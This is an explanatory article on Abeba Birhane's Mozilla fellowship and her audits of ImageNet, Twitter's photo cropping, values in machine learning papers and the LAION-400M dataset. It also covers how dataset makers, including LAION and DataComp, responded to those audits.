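# Abeba Birhane's Mozilla fellowship and audits of AI training datasets

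## The Mozilla fellowship and how web-scraped image datasets are built

Abeba Birhane is an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist who studies the data that companies and universities use to train artificial intelligence (AI). Much of her work consists of dataset audits, independent examinations of what a training dataset contains and how its makers assembled it. From March 2022 to May 2023 she was a Senior Fellow in Trustworthy AI at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser. Several of the audits are older than the fellowship. The best known, *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), appeared in October 2021 and examined LAION-400M, an open collection of about 414 million captioned images.

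### From cognitive science to dataset audits

Birhane started her doctorate at University College Dublin in embodied cognitive science, which treats thinking as something a living body does among other people and things, not only as computation inside a brain. She later moved the project to AI. Shandukani Mulaudzi wrote in a 2023 profile for Mozilla that Birhane met resistance and grew frustrated with how readily researchers set aside power and historical injustice.

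Birhane's earlier training still shows in the thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), which argues that people are complex systems whose behaviour keeps changing as they interact. A faithful model of such a system would have to be as complex as the system itself, so software that sorts people by past patterns treats them as fixed when they are not. This argument from principle cannot establish what any particular product does. Birhane turned to the data for evidence, reasoning that current AI owes its success to massive datasets and that auditing them gives a glimpse into the systems built on them.

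The first of these audits to have a large effect was a study with Vinay Uday Prabhu, then chief scientist at the start-up UnifyID. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) looked mainly at ImageNet, a set of more than 14 million labelled pictures that had driven a decade of progress in computer vision. Prabhu and Birhane studied the subset that researchers use most, which has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Because they couldn't inspect that many by eye, they first ran ready-made models to count faces, estimate age and gender, and score how likely each picture was to be sexually explicit. They then used the scores to decide where to search by hand. Five classes stood out: bikinis, two kinds of swimsuit, miniskirts and brassieres.

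One face-detection model found 101,070 people in the subset, and another, more prone to false alarms, found 132,201. According to Prabhu and Birhane, none of them had consented to being included. The hand search turned up 62 images that the pair classed as beach voyeurism, upskirt photographs, exposed genitals or pornography. These images raised concern for the people photographed, even though they were a tiny share of more than a million. Using reverse image search, Prabhu and Birhane could easily match some of the pictures to named individuals, including teachers and professors. They also conceded that guessing gender from appearance, which their own census relied on, is scientifically flawed.

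The problem with 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset from researchers at MIT and New York University, was its labels. The researchers took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and used software to collect pictures for each noun from image search engines. Because WordNet contains slurs, the dataset had slurs as categories. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 images were labelled with the N-word and that other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester".

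Prabhu and Birhane had recommended removing the offensive categories, but the makers withdrew the whole dataset. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), they explained that even a manual check could not guarantee the removal of every offensive image, because the pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels. By 1 July 2020 the dataset was offline, and its makers had asked researchers to delete their copies. Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) calls the withdrawal a direct result of the study. According to The Next Web, the immediate prompt was a message to MIT from the technology news site The Register. By then, more than 1,700 papers had cited the dataset, and withdrawing it could not undo the models already trained on it.

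### The fellowship and its outputs

Mozilla announced the fellowship on 1 March 2022. Mozilla's *Seven New Senior Fellows Selected* introduced six fellows in trustworthy AI, with terms of up to two years, and one in policy. The programme gives people already working on AI accountability "time, resources, tools, community, and amplification", according to Mozilla's *Senior Fellows* page. Birhane planned to audit widely used datasets, look for ways to clean them, and work out how they should be governed. Mulaudzi writes that her term lasted 15 months and ended in May 2023.

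On her fellow page, Mozilla credits two research projects to the fellowship. One compares LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of a much larger successor, to test whether hateful content increases with dataset size. The other is an audit of automatic photo cropping. Mozilla also lists interviews and shorter pieces. Its research library has a letter on the cognitive sciences from January 2023, an article on large language models in science from April, and a critique of mathematical modelling from June, a month after her fellowship ended.

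The LAION comparison belongs to the fellowship period, because LAION did not release the larger collection until the end of March 2022, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) records. The cropping audit predates the fellowship. Birhane's thesis, submitted in October 2021, already lists it as a 2022 conference paper, and the authors' own web version is dated 31 December 2021. The acknowledgements name Science Foundation Ireland as Birhane's funder and do not mention Mozilla. Yet Mozilla's *New Fellows Start Work to Fuel Trustworthy AI Movement*, written after the March announcement, says Birhane will publish cropping audits. The thesis also lists the LAION-400M audit and a study of the values in machine learning papers, so those predate the fellowship too.

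Mulaudzi's profile describes Birhane in 2023 as a consultant to Mozilla and an adjunct professor at Trinity College Dublin. In 2024 she founded the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity.

### The photo-cropping audit

Twitter used to crop tall photographs automatically to keep previews a uniform size. Its software predicted where a viewer would look first, called the most salient point, and cut a rectangle around it. In September 2020 users noticed that a tall image with Barack Obama's face at one end and Mitch McConnell's at the other was nearly always cropped to show McConnell. Others suspected that the tool's crops reflected a "male gaze", the film theorist Laura Mulvey's term for the presentation of women as objects for men to look at. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane tested both complaints on Twitter's tool and on equivalents from Google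 and Apple.

To test the second complaint, they gathered 336 full-length photographs of women at events such as the Emmy awards, all standing in front of walls of logos. They ran each picture through the three tools and sorted the crops by hand. Twitter's tool centred on the body and missed the face in 138 pictures, or 41% (95% confidence interval 36% to 46%). Google's did not include the whole face in three, and Apple's kept the face every time.

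The backdrop seems to have caused the failures. Where Twitter's crop missed the face, the salient point sat on a logo or a fashion accessory. The 41% failure rate therefore applies to one awkward kind of photograph and should not be generalized to all pictures of women. Twitter's own researchers found a far lower rate. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) sampled 100 tall celebrity photographs per gender and found that the crop missed the head in at most three of each hundred. Because the 336 pictures show only women, we cannot tell from them whether men in front of the same logos would have fared any better.

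To test the racial complaint, the team built 3,000 tall images, 500 for each of six pairings. Each followed the format of the Obama and McConnell picture, with one face at the top, one at the bottom and white space between, and a crop had room for only one face. The faces came from the Chicago Face Database, which has standardised photographs of 597 consenting people who stated their own race and gender. For each of the four pairings that mix race, the table gives the number of crops that kept the Black face, followed by the number that kept the white face. Google's two numbers add up to less than 500 because its tool sometimes kept the blank middle.

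| Faces in the image | Twitter | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man, white man | 206 / 294 | 265 / 128 | 363 / 137 |
| Black man, white woman | 52 / 448 | 299 / 99 | 389 / 111 |
| Black woman, white man | 256 / 244 | 196 / 193 | 385 / 115 |
| Black woman, white woman | 91 / 409 | 209 / 180 | 396 / 104 |
| Total of 2,000 | 605 / 1,395 | 969 / 600 | 1,533 / 467 |

Mozilla summarized the audit as showing that the tools "consistently favored white individuals over Black individuals". The counts support this only for Twitter's tool, and even there one pairing was nearly tied. Apple's tool heavily favored Black individuals in the published table, although Birhane told Computer Vision News (2022) that it preferred white faces. The paper finds racial bias in all three tools in the sense that each departed from an even split.

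These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the companies. Prabhu and colleagues warn that a small change to the lighting, the background or the image's proportions could radically alter which faces were kept, and that anyone could exploit this to get the result they wanted. They present the testing procedure as their main contribution. Twitter had already removed the tool in May 2021, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023).

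### How LAION built LAION-400M

The datasets in Birhane's later audits consist of image-text pairs, each an image stored with text that is supposed to describe it, unlike ImageNet, whose pictures were sorted into categories. CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, made such data valuable. It scores how well an image and a text match. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs from the internet. OpenAI kept those pairs private, and a volunteer effort called LAION set out to make an open equivalent.

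The text took little effort to collect, because web pages often attach a written description, known as alt text, to an image so that screen-reader software can read it aloud to blind users. Some alt text is a careful caption, but much of it is a file name, a product code or advertising. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) describe the following process in *LAION-400M*.

1. Software goes through files from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages, and extracts the address of every image that has alt text.
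2. It downloads the images and discards any pair with fewer than five characters of text or an image file under 5 kilobytes. It also removes duplicates.
3. CLIP converts each image and each text into a list of numbers, and the software computes how similar the two lists are.
4. Pairs that score below 0.3 go. The team chose this cut-off by looking at examples.
5. The same CLIP numbers serve to filter out illegal content and to give each remaining image an NSFW tag, an estimate of whether it is sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe. The tag flagged under 1% of images, which stayed in the dataset for users to filter out if they wished.
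6. LAION publishes the links, the texts and the accompanying data, including the similarity score and the tag.

The similarity score in step 3 is the cosine similarity. If CLIP turns an image into the list $u$ and a text into the list $v$, then

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides out their lengths, so that only direction counts. CLIP's lists run to hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a photograph of a dog becomes (3, 4) and the text "a brown dog" becomes (4, 3). The top is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, both lists have length 5, and the score is 24/25, or 0.96. Now suppose the alt text was "free shipping" and became (12, −5). The top is 36 − 20 = 16, the lengths are 5 and 13, and the score is 16/65, about 0.25. The first pair stays and the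 second goes. (Real CLIP scores are much more bunched together, and a decent caption often lands only a little above 0.3.)

The CLIP step removes most of the candidate pairs. For LAION-5B, the successor dataset, *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports 50 billion pairs before this step and 5.85 billion after it, or about 12%. The score measures only how well the text and picture match, based on what CLIP learned from OpenAI's unreleased data. A pornographic image with an accurate pornographic caption can therefore pass as easily as the dog picture. In *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, Schuhmann (2021) warned users at release that the collection was "non-curated" and not meant for real-world products.

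### Why outsiders can audit an open dataset

Anyone can download the images in LAION-400M. Schuhmann and colleagues released a tool that retrieves 100 million images in about 20 hours on a single machine, and a website for searching the images by phrase. An auditor can therefore count words in the captions, look at the matching images and check whether the NSFW tags are right, and a sceptic can repeat the work. However, LAION distributes links rather than the images themselves, so the dataset shrinks as websites take images down, and two audits a year apart will not cover exactly the same images.

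None of this is possible with a private collection. Prabhu and Birhane's example in 2020 was JFT-300M, a Google dataset of more than 300 million images. Outsiders knew very little about it, and Google had never officially explained what the initials stood for. More is known about how OpenAI collected the training data for CLIP. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) recounts that OpenAI searched for image-text pairs matching roughly 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. The pairs remain unpublished. Outsiders can still test what a closed system does, as the cropping audit did with Twitter, Google and Apple, but they cannot learn from such tests whose photographs went into it or what the captions said.

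Prabhu and Birhane concluded that makers should open their datasets, since an audit is "a first step towards a responsible scientific endeavour". An awkward side effect is that criticism falls on those who publish their datasets. An audit of LAION-400M is direct evidence about that dataset and the models trained on it. It also gives reason to suspect similar material in private datasets scraped from the same web, but their owners may have filtered more or less strictly than LAION did, and only they can check.

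## What highly cited machine learning papers value

People who build datasets learn what counts as good work from the research field around them. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and four colleagues tried to find out what that field rewards by reading its most influential papers. They posted a first version in June 2021 and revised it for the June 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, where it won one of two distinguished paper awards. The revised version lists Birhane's Mozilla affiliation and reports 59 values, down from 67 in the first. Both numbers still circulate, partly because AIhub's *Congratulations to the winners of the FAccT2022 distinguished paper awards!* (2022) reprinted the old abstract.

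### How the team read the papers

The team took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, for the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Errors in the citation database let in one paper from 2010 and another that never appeared at NeurIPS because of a retraction. Conference papers suited the study because limited space makes authors choose what to emphasise. The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences by hand. They recorded how the authors justified the project, what values each sentence promoted, whether the authors discussed possible harm, and who employed and funded them.

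A "value" here is a property people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, such as speed in an antelope, so the term covers accuracy as well as justice. The team began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature. They annotated ten randomly chosen papers together, adding new values as they found them and discussing them until everyone agreed. They then annotated the full set of papers, adding values only by consensus, and eventually checked every sentence for 75 values. For the main results, they merged closely related values, counting accuracy, for instance, as performance.

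Here is how an annotator might mark this invented sentence: "Our simple method trains twice as fast as the best earlier system and is more accurate on four standard datasets."

| Words | Value marked | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| "simple" | Simplicity | Simplicity |
| "trains twice as fast" | Reduced training time | Efficiency |
| "the best earlier system" | Building on recent work | Building on past work |
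| "more accurate" | Accuracy | Performance |
| "on four standard datasets" | Generalization | Generalization |

A second annotator might reasonably leave out the last row, since the sentence makes no promise about data beyond those four datasets.

To see how often this kind of disagreement arose, pairs of annotators both marked 40% of the papers. They agreed 87% of the time on the values in sentences. That sounds better than it is. Most values are absent from most sentences, so two people who rarely mark anything will agree often by luck. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

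$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two annotators look for one value in 100 sentences and each finds it in ten. By chance they would both say yes 1% of the time and both say no 81% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.82. If they actually agree on 90 sentences, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

Birhane and colleagues report a kappa of 0.45 for agreement on the values in each paper, using a variant for items that can carry several labels, and call this moderate agreement. Birhane's thesis, which predates the revision, gives 0.61 with a different variant. The annotators agreed more on simpler judgements, with 0.60 for whether a paper justified itself by a societal need and 0.79 for whether it discussed negative effects. They also largely agreed on how the values ranked by frequency, scoring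 0.80 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the labels on any single paper. The total of 59 values is even less certain, and the team acknowledges that other researchers might make somewhat different choices.

### What the papers contained

In the 2022 version, performance is the most common value, found in 96% of papers. Next are generalization, meaning that a method also works on other data or tasks (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). A paper that praises efficiency in passing counts as much toward these percentages as one devoted to it. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the annotators looked for such ethical values from the start.

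Sixty-eight percent of the papers mentioned no societal need or impact. Fifteen percent explained how the project connected to a societal need, and only 4% did so rigorously. The standard for rigor was fairly lenient, since a discussion only had to be as detailed as a typical discussion of the project's technical implications and didn't have to persuade the annotators. Most mentions of real-world use came in the introduction, and the papers seldom returned to them.

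Ninety-eight percent of the papers did not mention possible negative effects, including papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video. One paper discussed such effects, and another raised the possibility of them.

The team also found that corporate ties rose steeply. Each figure below is a share of all the annotated papers from that pair of years.

| Tie | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
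|---|---|---|
| An author at any company | 24% | 55% |
| An author at a Big Tech company | 13% | 47% |
| An author at, or funding from, any company | 45% | 79% |
| An author at, or funding from, a Big Tech company | 21% | 66% |

The paper's introduction describes the last row as a share of company-linked papers only, but the results section presents it as a share of all papers. If the results section is right, Big Tech's share of company-linked papers rose from about 47% to 84%. "Big Tech" here means 15 firms, including Google and Microsoft but also OpenAI and Uber. Of the later papers, 81% still had a university tie, since many papers have ties to both universities and companies.

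### The argument about centralised power

Birhane and colleagues argue from these findings that the field defines and applies its leading values in ways that centralise power. By centralising power, they mean disproportionately benefiting the already powerful while neglecting society's least advantaged.

Part of the reasoning comes from *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020); Ravit Dotan is an author of both papers. Its example is deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and became dominant after its success in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Deep learning works best with a lot of data and computing power. As it spread, researchers increasingly tested all methods with large amounts of both, which favours whoever can pay for them. In such tests, a method that did better with little data would look worse than it was.

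Birhane and colleagues extend this to the values they found, one at a time.

- **Performance.** Researchers usually average over individual predictions, giving each the same weight. Suppose a test set has 950 pictures of one group of people and 50 of another. A model that gets 98% of the first group right and 50% of the second still scores 95.6%. Performance tests also tend to assume very large datasets, which not everyone can obtain or process.
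- **Generalization.** The field prizes a single model that works everywhere. Institutions therefore gather data from many domains and force it into a common form, where they might have designed something for one community's needs.
- **Efficiency.** A cheaper method can save resources or let its owner build something bigger. Of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15% valued needing few resources, which comes to about 13 papers. Many presented evidence that efficiency helps with scaling up, and none presented evidence that it helps communities with few resources.
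- **Novelty.** Credit goes mainly to new techniques. Criticism of an existing dataset earns little, so researchers go on testing against the same datasets for years. By this account, an audit like Prabhu and Birhane's study of ImageNet is the sort of work the field undervalues.

The counts show which merits authors advertise and where those authors work. Claims about who gained from the research are interpretation, because the study did not measure that. Efficiency is the clearest example. The paper quotes a description of an image model with 8.4 times fewer parameters than its best rival. A small laboratory can benefit from a smaller model whatever its authors intended, but the annotations don't show whether small or large laboratories benefited more.

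Birhane and colleagues don't show that company-linked papers express different values from the others, and with performance at 96%, there is hardly any room for a difference on that value. They say only that the corporate presence is "consistent with" power-centralising values, and they leave the causal claim to other writers. The argument is plausible, especially about the cost of competing on large datasets, but it rests much more on their reading of the texts than on the percentages.

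### Objections to the sample and the standard

Birhane and colleagues chose the 100 papers deliberately (purposive sampling) because, they argue, highly cited papers both reflect and shape what the field admires. They present the study as a close reading of these papers and leave the question of how far the results generalize to later work. That is fair as long as readers don't take "68% of highly cited papers" to mean "68% of machine learning papers". Selecting papers by citation count may also skew the results, since a general-purpose method can attract citations from across the field, while a paper about one social problem has a smaller audience.

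As a rough check on a larger set, they used their annotations to train simple word-based classifiers and ran them on the NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008 to 2020. The relative frequencies of the values were broadly similar to those in the annotated papers. But most of the classifiers scored about 0.5 or less on F1, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are correct with the share of relevant sentences that are found. A perfect score is 1. The team told readers to be highly sceptical of the result.

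The sample also stops in 2019, because 2018 and 2019 were the latest years available when the annotation began. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring a statement of broader impact, and in 2021 it replaced this with a prompt in a checklist (*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work*, 2024). NeurIPS (2026) still makes the checklist compulsory and asks authors to consider negative societal impacts, but doesn't require a section on them. The 98% figure describes papers from before these changes, so it can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

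Societal questions seem to have remained a low priority. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, ran a classifier over 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. The main research question was societal in 12% of them, with no clear trend over the period. But teams made up only of computer scientists produced 71% of the societally oriented sentences in 2024, up from 49% in 2014. The measure counts medical imaging and hate-speech detection as societal, and it ignores whether authors are worried or enthusiastic. It therefore helps show how rarely papers address societal needs, but reveals little about whether they discuss harms.

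A third complaint is that a technical paper should perhaps stick to its technique and leave social effects to people trained to study them. Birhane and colleagues reply that none of the papers gave this or any other reason for saying nothing about harm, and that authors did mention real-world applications when these made the work look useful. The reply works well for a paper on face-swapping but is weaker for a proof about how a training algorithm converges, where almost any statement about social effects would be guesswork.

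Three of the same researchers later examined the question in computer vision, where the uses are easier to trace. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) annotated 100 computer vision papers and 100 patents that cite such papers, counting only uses described in the documents. In 90% of the documents, the technology could extract data about people, and in 68% it could extract data specifically about their bodies or body parts. They then analysed more than 40,000 documents by computer. Among papers cited by at least one patent, the share cited by a surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. A patent counted as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one surveillance-related word, so 79% may be too high. Still, researchers in this field can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen such uses. The study later appeared in *Nature*,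 as Trinity College Dublin announced.

### Later studies that automated the method

The largest follow-up, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), covers computer science as a whole. Jiang, August and colleagues collected 226,600 abstracts from 86 publication venues, dating from 2013 to 2022. They reduced the scheme to ten values, including performance, novelty, efficiency, generalizability and societal implications. Two of them labelled 1,032 sentences, one from each of 12 abstracts per venue, and the team used these to build lists of words that indicate each value. On sentences held back for testing, the lists reached F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.88. The lists outperformed a large language model on at least five of the ten values.

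Papers in computer vision and related AI fields stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. This matches the hand-annotated results and suggests that they weren't specific to the most cited papers. But Jiang and colleagues found that papers in computer architecture and operating systems also stress efficiency and performance. Those look like ordinary engineering values, so finding them in a machine learning paper is weak evidence of anything peculiar to that field or its sponsors. Papers in fields that border on other disciplines, such as human-computer interaction, mentioned openness more and novelty less. In the AI fields, seven of the ten values became more frequent over the decade, which may only mean that authors learned to advertise their work more explicitly.

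An automated analysis that uses a fixed list of ten values cannot identify any others, which was the main reason Birhane and colleagues gave for reading papers by hand. Jiang and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about full papers from abstracts, which are unlikely to discuss harms.

*Research Borderlands* (Bhatt, August and Antoniak, 2025) examined introductions instead of abstracts, using 81,178 papers from 11 computer science communities. When its word lists for the same ten values flagged a sentence, they were right about 73% of the time. Separately, a language model identified sentences containing quantitative evidence. Papers in machine learning, language processing and AI varied least in how much of this evidence they used, so using numbers appears to be a firm convention in those fields. Education and economics papers also used a lot, but the amount varied much more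 from paper to paper.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to training data, studying datasets of the kind developers use to tune chatbots toward answers that people prefer. Of 6,501 items from an Anthropic dataset, they labelled 37% as information seeking, 31% as wisdom or knowledge, and 3% as justice and human or animal rights. They gave each item a single label, so these percentages can't be compared with Birhane's, where one paper could count towards dozens of values. The dataset also includes answers that people rejected, and a question about a recipe counts as information seeking whatever the dataset's developers care about.

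## The 2021 audit of LAION-400M and how dataset makers responded

LAION announced the LAION-400M dataset in August 2021. By October, Birhane, Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe of the University of Edinburgh had audited it and described their findings in *Multimodal datasets*.

### Ordinary searches, pornographic results

Machine learning researchers were complaining that harmless queries on LAION's search page for the dataset brought up pornography and violence. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe tested the version live on 12 September 2021. They searched for family words such as "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother), nationalities such as "Indian" and "Nigerian", and plain adjectives such as "big" and "small". All of these returned images that clearly came from pornographic websites, and they also found images of sexual violence. They considered the results for "CEO", "terrorist" and "best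 president" stereotyped and centred on Europe and the English-speaking world.

The searches prove that such images were in the dataset, but not how common they were or why the search page returned them. The page used CLIP to match queries with images. If CLIP had learned to associate "Latina" with pornography, it could have put a small number of pornographic images at the top of the results. Even if LAION was right that under 1% of the images were NSFW, there could still have been nearly four million of them, enough to fill many pages of results.

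### Counting the captions

To examine the data separately from the search tool, the authors went through the dataset's own files and extracted every entry whose caption contained "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), "nun" or "Latina". They counted how many of those entries also had one of seven terms in the caption or the image's web address: "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" and a common swear word. They also looked up the NSFW tag LAION had given each of these entries.

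| Word in caption | Entries | Also had a listed term | Tagged "unlikely" | Tagged "unsure" | Tagged "NSFW" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 9,327 | 2,291 | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 1,623 | 863 | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 4,013 | 5,724 | 918 |

The tag marked 164 of the 11,782 entries in the "Desi" row (1.4%) as NSFW and rated 79% of the 11,782 as unlikely to be. Removing only the images tagged "NSFW" would have left nearly all of these entries in the dataset. LAION had described the tag as more likely to flag too many images than too few.

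The count is crude because some of the terms also have innocent meanings. "Hot" can describe soup, and "adult" can be a costume size. The paper doesn't state whether a term had to match a whole word. If it didn't, "hot" would also match "photo" and "hotel", which are common in web addresses, and the percentages could be much too high. The paper also doesn't break the count down by term, so readers can't see what it would be without "hot".

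The comparison with the tag also has a problem, because the tag rates the image while the word list rates the text. Some of the mismatches may be harmless pictures with sexual captions, and the authors report finding a category of those.

We also can't estimate a rate for the whole dataset from the three words. They cover only about 89,000 entries, or 0.02% of the total, and Birhane and her co-authors chose them because searches for them kept returning pornography. Without a comparison word, such as "uncle" or "European", we can't tell how much worse the entries for words about women were than those for other words. Still, the count didn't use CLIP to find entries, so it is evidence that the search page was not the whole problem. Birhane and her co-authors present the count as a demonstration and write that proper filtering would need far more sophisticated techniques.

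### CLIP as a filter

LAION had also used CLIP to filter the dataset, dropping every image-caption pair that scored below 0.3. To show how this could go wrong, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe used CLIP to score a well-known portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins against two captions. A caption that accurately described it as a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, while one that called her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31. If both captions had turned up on the web, LAION's filter would have kept only the sexist one.

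Similarly, for a portrait of Barack Obama, a caption that identified him as a former president fell below the cut-off, while one that repeated the conspiracy theory about his birthplace passed.

Birhane and her co-authors blame gender bias in CLIP for the astronaut result, but the test can't isolate it. The second caption also mentions a smile and an orange jumpsuit, both visible in the picture, and these extra details may have raised the score. Changing one word at a time would have been a fairer test. The examples are also hand-picked, though the researchers reply that the point is how easy they were to produce. The examples show that a fixed cut-off can reject a true caption in favour of an insulting one, but not how often this happened across 414 million pairs.

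Birhane and her co-authors had other reasons to distrust CLIP as a filter. OpenAI had found in tests that CLIP put about 14% of faces labelled Black into demeaning categories. In its documentation, OpenAI also ruled out any deployed use of the model and advised against even small-scale image search without thorough testing.

### The "scale beats noise" dispute

Google researchers made the case for collecting data first and worrying less about its quality. Conceptual Captions, an earlier dataset, had relied on strict filters, and its image filter alone discarded more than 65% of the candidates. In 2021 the team behind ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, skipped the resource-intensive steps and trained on more than a billion image-text pairs. They argued that the dataset's size would make up for bad captions because correct ones would outweigh them. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe call this the belief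 that "scale beats noise".

They object that "noise" is a convenient word for captions that demean people, and that it makes careful selection look like an obstacle. Their observations also suggest why averaging might fail. Averaging cancels random errors, but they found that words such as "mom", "nun" and "sister" often appear in captions for explicit images. Suppose that 5% of the pictures captioned "nun" are random mistakes, such as cars and sandwiches, and 15% are pornographic. With a hundred times as much data, a model would still learn nothing consistent from the random mistakes, but it would see a hundred times as many pornographic pictures captioned "nun".

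The ALIGN team was partly right about accuracy. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained the same model on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B-en. With equal amounts of training, the larger dataset raised accuracy on ImageNet from 73.9% to 75.4%. But selection can matter more than size. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) reached 79.2% with 1.4 billion carefully chosen pairs, against 73.1% with the 2.3 billion pairs of LAION-2B-en, using the same model design and amount of training. This weakens the idea that filtering is a waste of money. But they chose the pairs to improve test scores, so the result doesn't show how filtering affects the people in the pictures.

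Birhane and her co-authors also argue that collecting data costs far less than cleaning it. LAION estimated that every $5,000 in donations would add at least a billion image-text pairs. ImageNet is far smaller than LAION-400M, yet its makers took until 2019, ten years after its release, to recommend removing 2,674 of its 2,832 categories of people. In 2021 researchers were still training on the unfiltered version.

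Auditing a dataset like this can harm the people who have to look at the images. Birhane and her two co-authors reported nausea and headaches, and they worked away from their offices so that colleagues wouldn't see the images.

### Why the authors opposed withdrawal

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe nevertheless wanted LAION-400M to stay available to researchers, and they praised LAION for making public a kind of dataset that companies keep private. They also doubted that withdrawing datasets works. According to a study the audit cites, 80 Million Tiny Images and two other datasets remained easy to find on file-sharing sites after their makers retracted them, and researchers kept using them in hundreds of papers.

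LAION had released the dataset under CC-BY 4.0, which lets anyone use it for any purpose, including commercial ones, if they give credit. Birhane and her co-authors proposed a non-commercial, research-only licence instead, which would give people time to study the data and build better filters. They acknowledged that this would do nothing for the rights of the people pictured.

They left open the harder question of who could release a dataset if organisations shouldn't release ones they can't clean. Perhaps only the largest companies could, and they were keeping their data private.

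### Safeguards in LAION-5B and DataComp

Schuhmann and colleagues did not cite the audit in LAION's own paper on the dataset, which came out a month later, in November 2021. LAION's response came with LAION-5B in March 2022. In the announcement, Beaumont (2022) warned of "strongly discomforting and disturbing content" and recommended the dataset for research only. Each image now had a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe, instead of a three-way tag, and users could set their own threshold.

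In the full paper on LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues cite the audit as an example of the investigations that followed LAION-400M, and they write that they improved the tagging "motivated by these findings". This is the clearest credit any dataset maker gave the audit.

The new classifier correctly classified 96% of 3,000 hand-labelled images. It flagged about 3% of LAION-5B, while the old tag had flagged under 1% of LAION-400M. The higher rate could reflect a better detector, a different threshold or a larger share of explicit images. LAION kept the flagged images in the dataset so that researchers could study them. Even an error rate of one in a thousand would mislabel nearly six million of the dataset's 5.85 billion images.

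LAION adopted the audit's advice on research use but didn't make it binding. In its documentation for LAION-5B, LAION says it agrees with Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe and authorises the dataset "for purely academic endeavors". But it kept the CC-BY 4.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The LAION-5B paper also lists Stable Diffusion, a publicly released image generator, among the dataset's uses.

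DataComp is a competition in which teams choose the best training set from a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Its makers, several of them from LAION, removed material as well as tagging it. Gadre and colleagues come close to explicitly crediting the 2021 audit. They describe it and, in the next sentence, explain that they removed NSFW content and blurred faces "to combat toxicity".

They ran one classifier on the text and another on the images, and discarded any pair that either flagged. This removed about 19% of the 16.8 billion pairs.

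DataComp's protections have gaps. It distributes links, so the original photographs remain unblurred on the web, and its licence is also CC-BY 4.0. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 audit in which Hong and others found sensitive personal information in the pool.

### The Stanford report and Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew its datasets in December 2023 because of a different investigation. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. Thiel mainly used software that compares an image's digital fingerprint with databases of known illegal images, so the researchers didn't have to view any. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the search found hundreds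 of known images, and a Canadian child-protection organisation confirmed matches where it could.

Neither the report's abstract nor Stanford's summary mentions the 2021 audit. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had written that LAION-400M contained illegal images and had asked what rate of such images anyone could accept, but they had not checked the dataset against databases of known illegal images. A commentary in Tech Policy Press later connected the audit to the report. According to the commentary, LAION had not consulted child-safety experts and had relied on CLIP for filtering even though, as Birhane had pointed out, CLIP's makers had warned against such use.

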